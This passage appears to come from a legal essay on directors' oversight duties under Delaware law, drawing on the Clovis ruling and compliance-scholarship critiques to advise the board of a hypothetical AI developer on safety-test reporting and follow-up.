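Managers publicly reported rates of about 60%, which included unconfirmed responses. The directors' own papers showed this. One slide marked the figure "Unconfirmed", and a December 2014 report warned that the rate could fall below 50%. A later slide compared Roci's mixture of confirmed and unconfirmed responses with its competitor's confirmed rate. The directors still signed an annual report and a prospectus that repeated the inflated figures. In November 2015 Clovis disclosed a confirmed rate as low as 28% to 34%, and its shares fell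 70%.

Shareholders obtained about 3,000 pages through books-and-records demands before they sued. Slights doubted that they could prove a first-prong claim, since a committee was responsible for regulatory compliance and the board discussed the trial at every meeting. But he let the second-prong claim proceed, largely because of what the board's papers showed. He warned that the shareholders might have trouble proving that the oversight failure caused the loss, because Roci might not have worked.

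Two parts of the ruling should worry an AI developer's board. First, the warnings were partly labels on slides. Suppose a slide shows that a model passed a biological-weapons test, with a footnote that staff ran only half of it, and the public transparency report omits the footnote. A director who has seen both documents has the kind of information Clovis's directors had. Second, Slights inferred that the directors understood the figures partly because of their expertise. A safety committee of AI researchers will find it harder to claim that it didn't understand such a footnote.

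#### Why directors should still want the reports

A red flag leads to liability only if directors consciously ignore it. On the facts alleged, Clovis's directors received warnings for well over a year, did nothing, and signed public documents that contradicted those warnings. Slights noted that the duty "does not demand omniscience," and the 2026 Boeing ruling showed that it does not require success either. For Fernhollow, the follow-up on September 29 matters more than whether the late test appears in the June minutes.

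Choosing not to know is also dangerous. If an AI developer's general counsel proposes a reporting system and a director emails back that the board would be safer without one, that email could become the best evidence of bad faith in a lawsuit. The board will receive some warnings anyway, because California requires the company to share employees' disclosures with directors, and regulators and journalists will supply others. Without regular reports, directors would get those warnings without managers' explanations or a list of fixes.

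Fear of lawsuits can still make board papers vaguer. Shareholders now have a harder time obtaining emails before a suit, so managers have a reason to put their frank opinions in an email and a milder version in the board paper. Each quarter, internal audit could compare one board paper with the messages and test records behind it, and tell the committee about any warning the paper left out.

The objection is strongest against a board that collects reports and does nothing with them. Such a board would be better off with fewer reports and more follow-up. If no director has asked about a report for a year, the committee should shorten it, combine it with another, or drop it if no law requires it.

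### Do reporting systems become paper exercises?

Some scholars doubt that compliance systems do much good. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that American law rewards companies for having internal compliance structures despite little evidence that these deter misconduct, and that the structures may mainly be window dressing that reduces a company's liability. In *Working Law* (2016), a study of employment discrimination, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that judges often treated policies and complaint procedures as evidence of fairness without asking whether they worked.

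Delaware's oversight cases are open to the same criticism, since a judge who looks mainly at minutes rewards companies that write good ones. The law firm Morris James made this point about *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017), in which the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of an oversight suit. The firm observed that minutes rarely show clear notice of misconduct without also recording a promise of some correction, and questioned how sincere such promises are. A dishonest board could write Fernhollow's adequate entry and never check whether the chief executive reserved the chips.

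There is little evidence on whether oversight suits make companies obey the law. A 2007 study of derivative suits in general, by Stephen Ferris and colleagues, found that the proportion of outside directors rose after shareholders sued. This changes who supervises managers, but it may or may not change what employees do. Boeing's record is mixed, since a door plug blew off one of its planes less than two years after the settlement that strengthened its safety committee. Nobody can know whether there would have been more accidents without the settlement.

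This criticism is a good reason to judge a reporting system by its effects. Once a year, the safety committee could list the decisions that changed because of its papers, such as a postponed release, a repeated test or a larger budget. If the list is empty, either managers were right about everything or the committee is receiving reports without acting on them. The committee could also reopen five completed follow-up tasks and ask for proof that someone did the work.

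Directors don't have to rely on managers' summaries for this. Section 220 gives every director a right to examine company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company claims a purpose is improper, it has to prove it. The restrictions on shareholders' access to emails don't apply to directors. A director who doubts that the monitoring test was only four days late can ask to see the test log.
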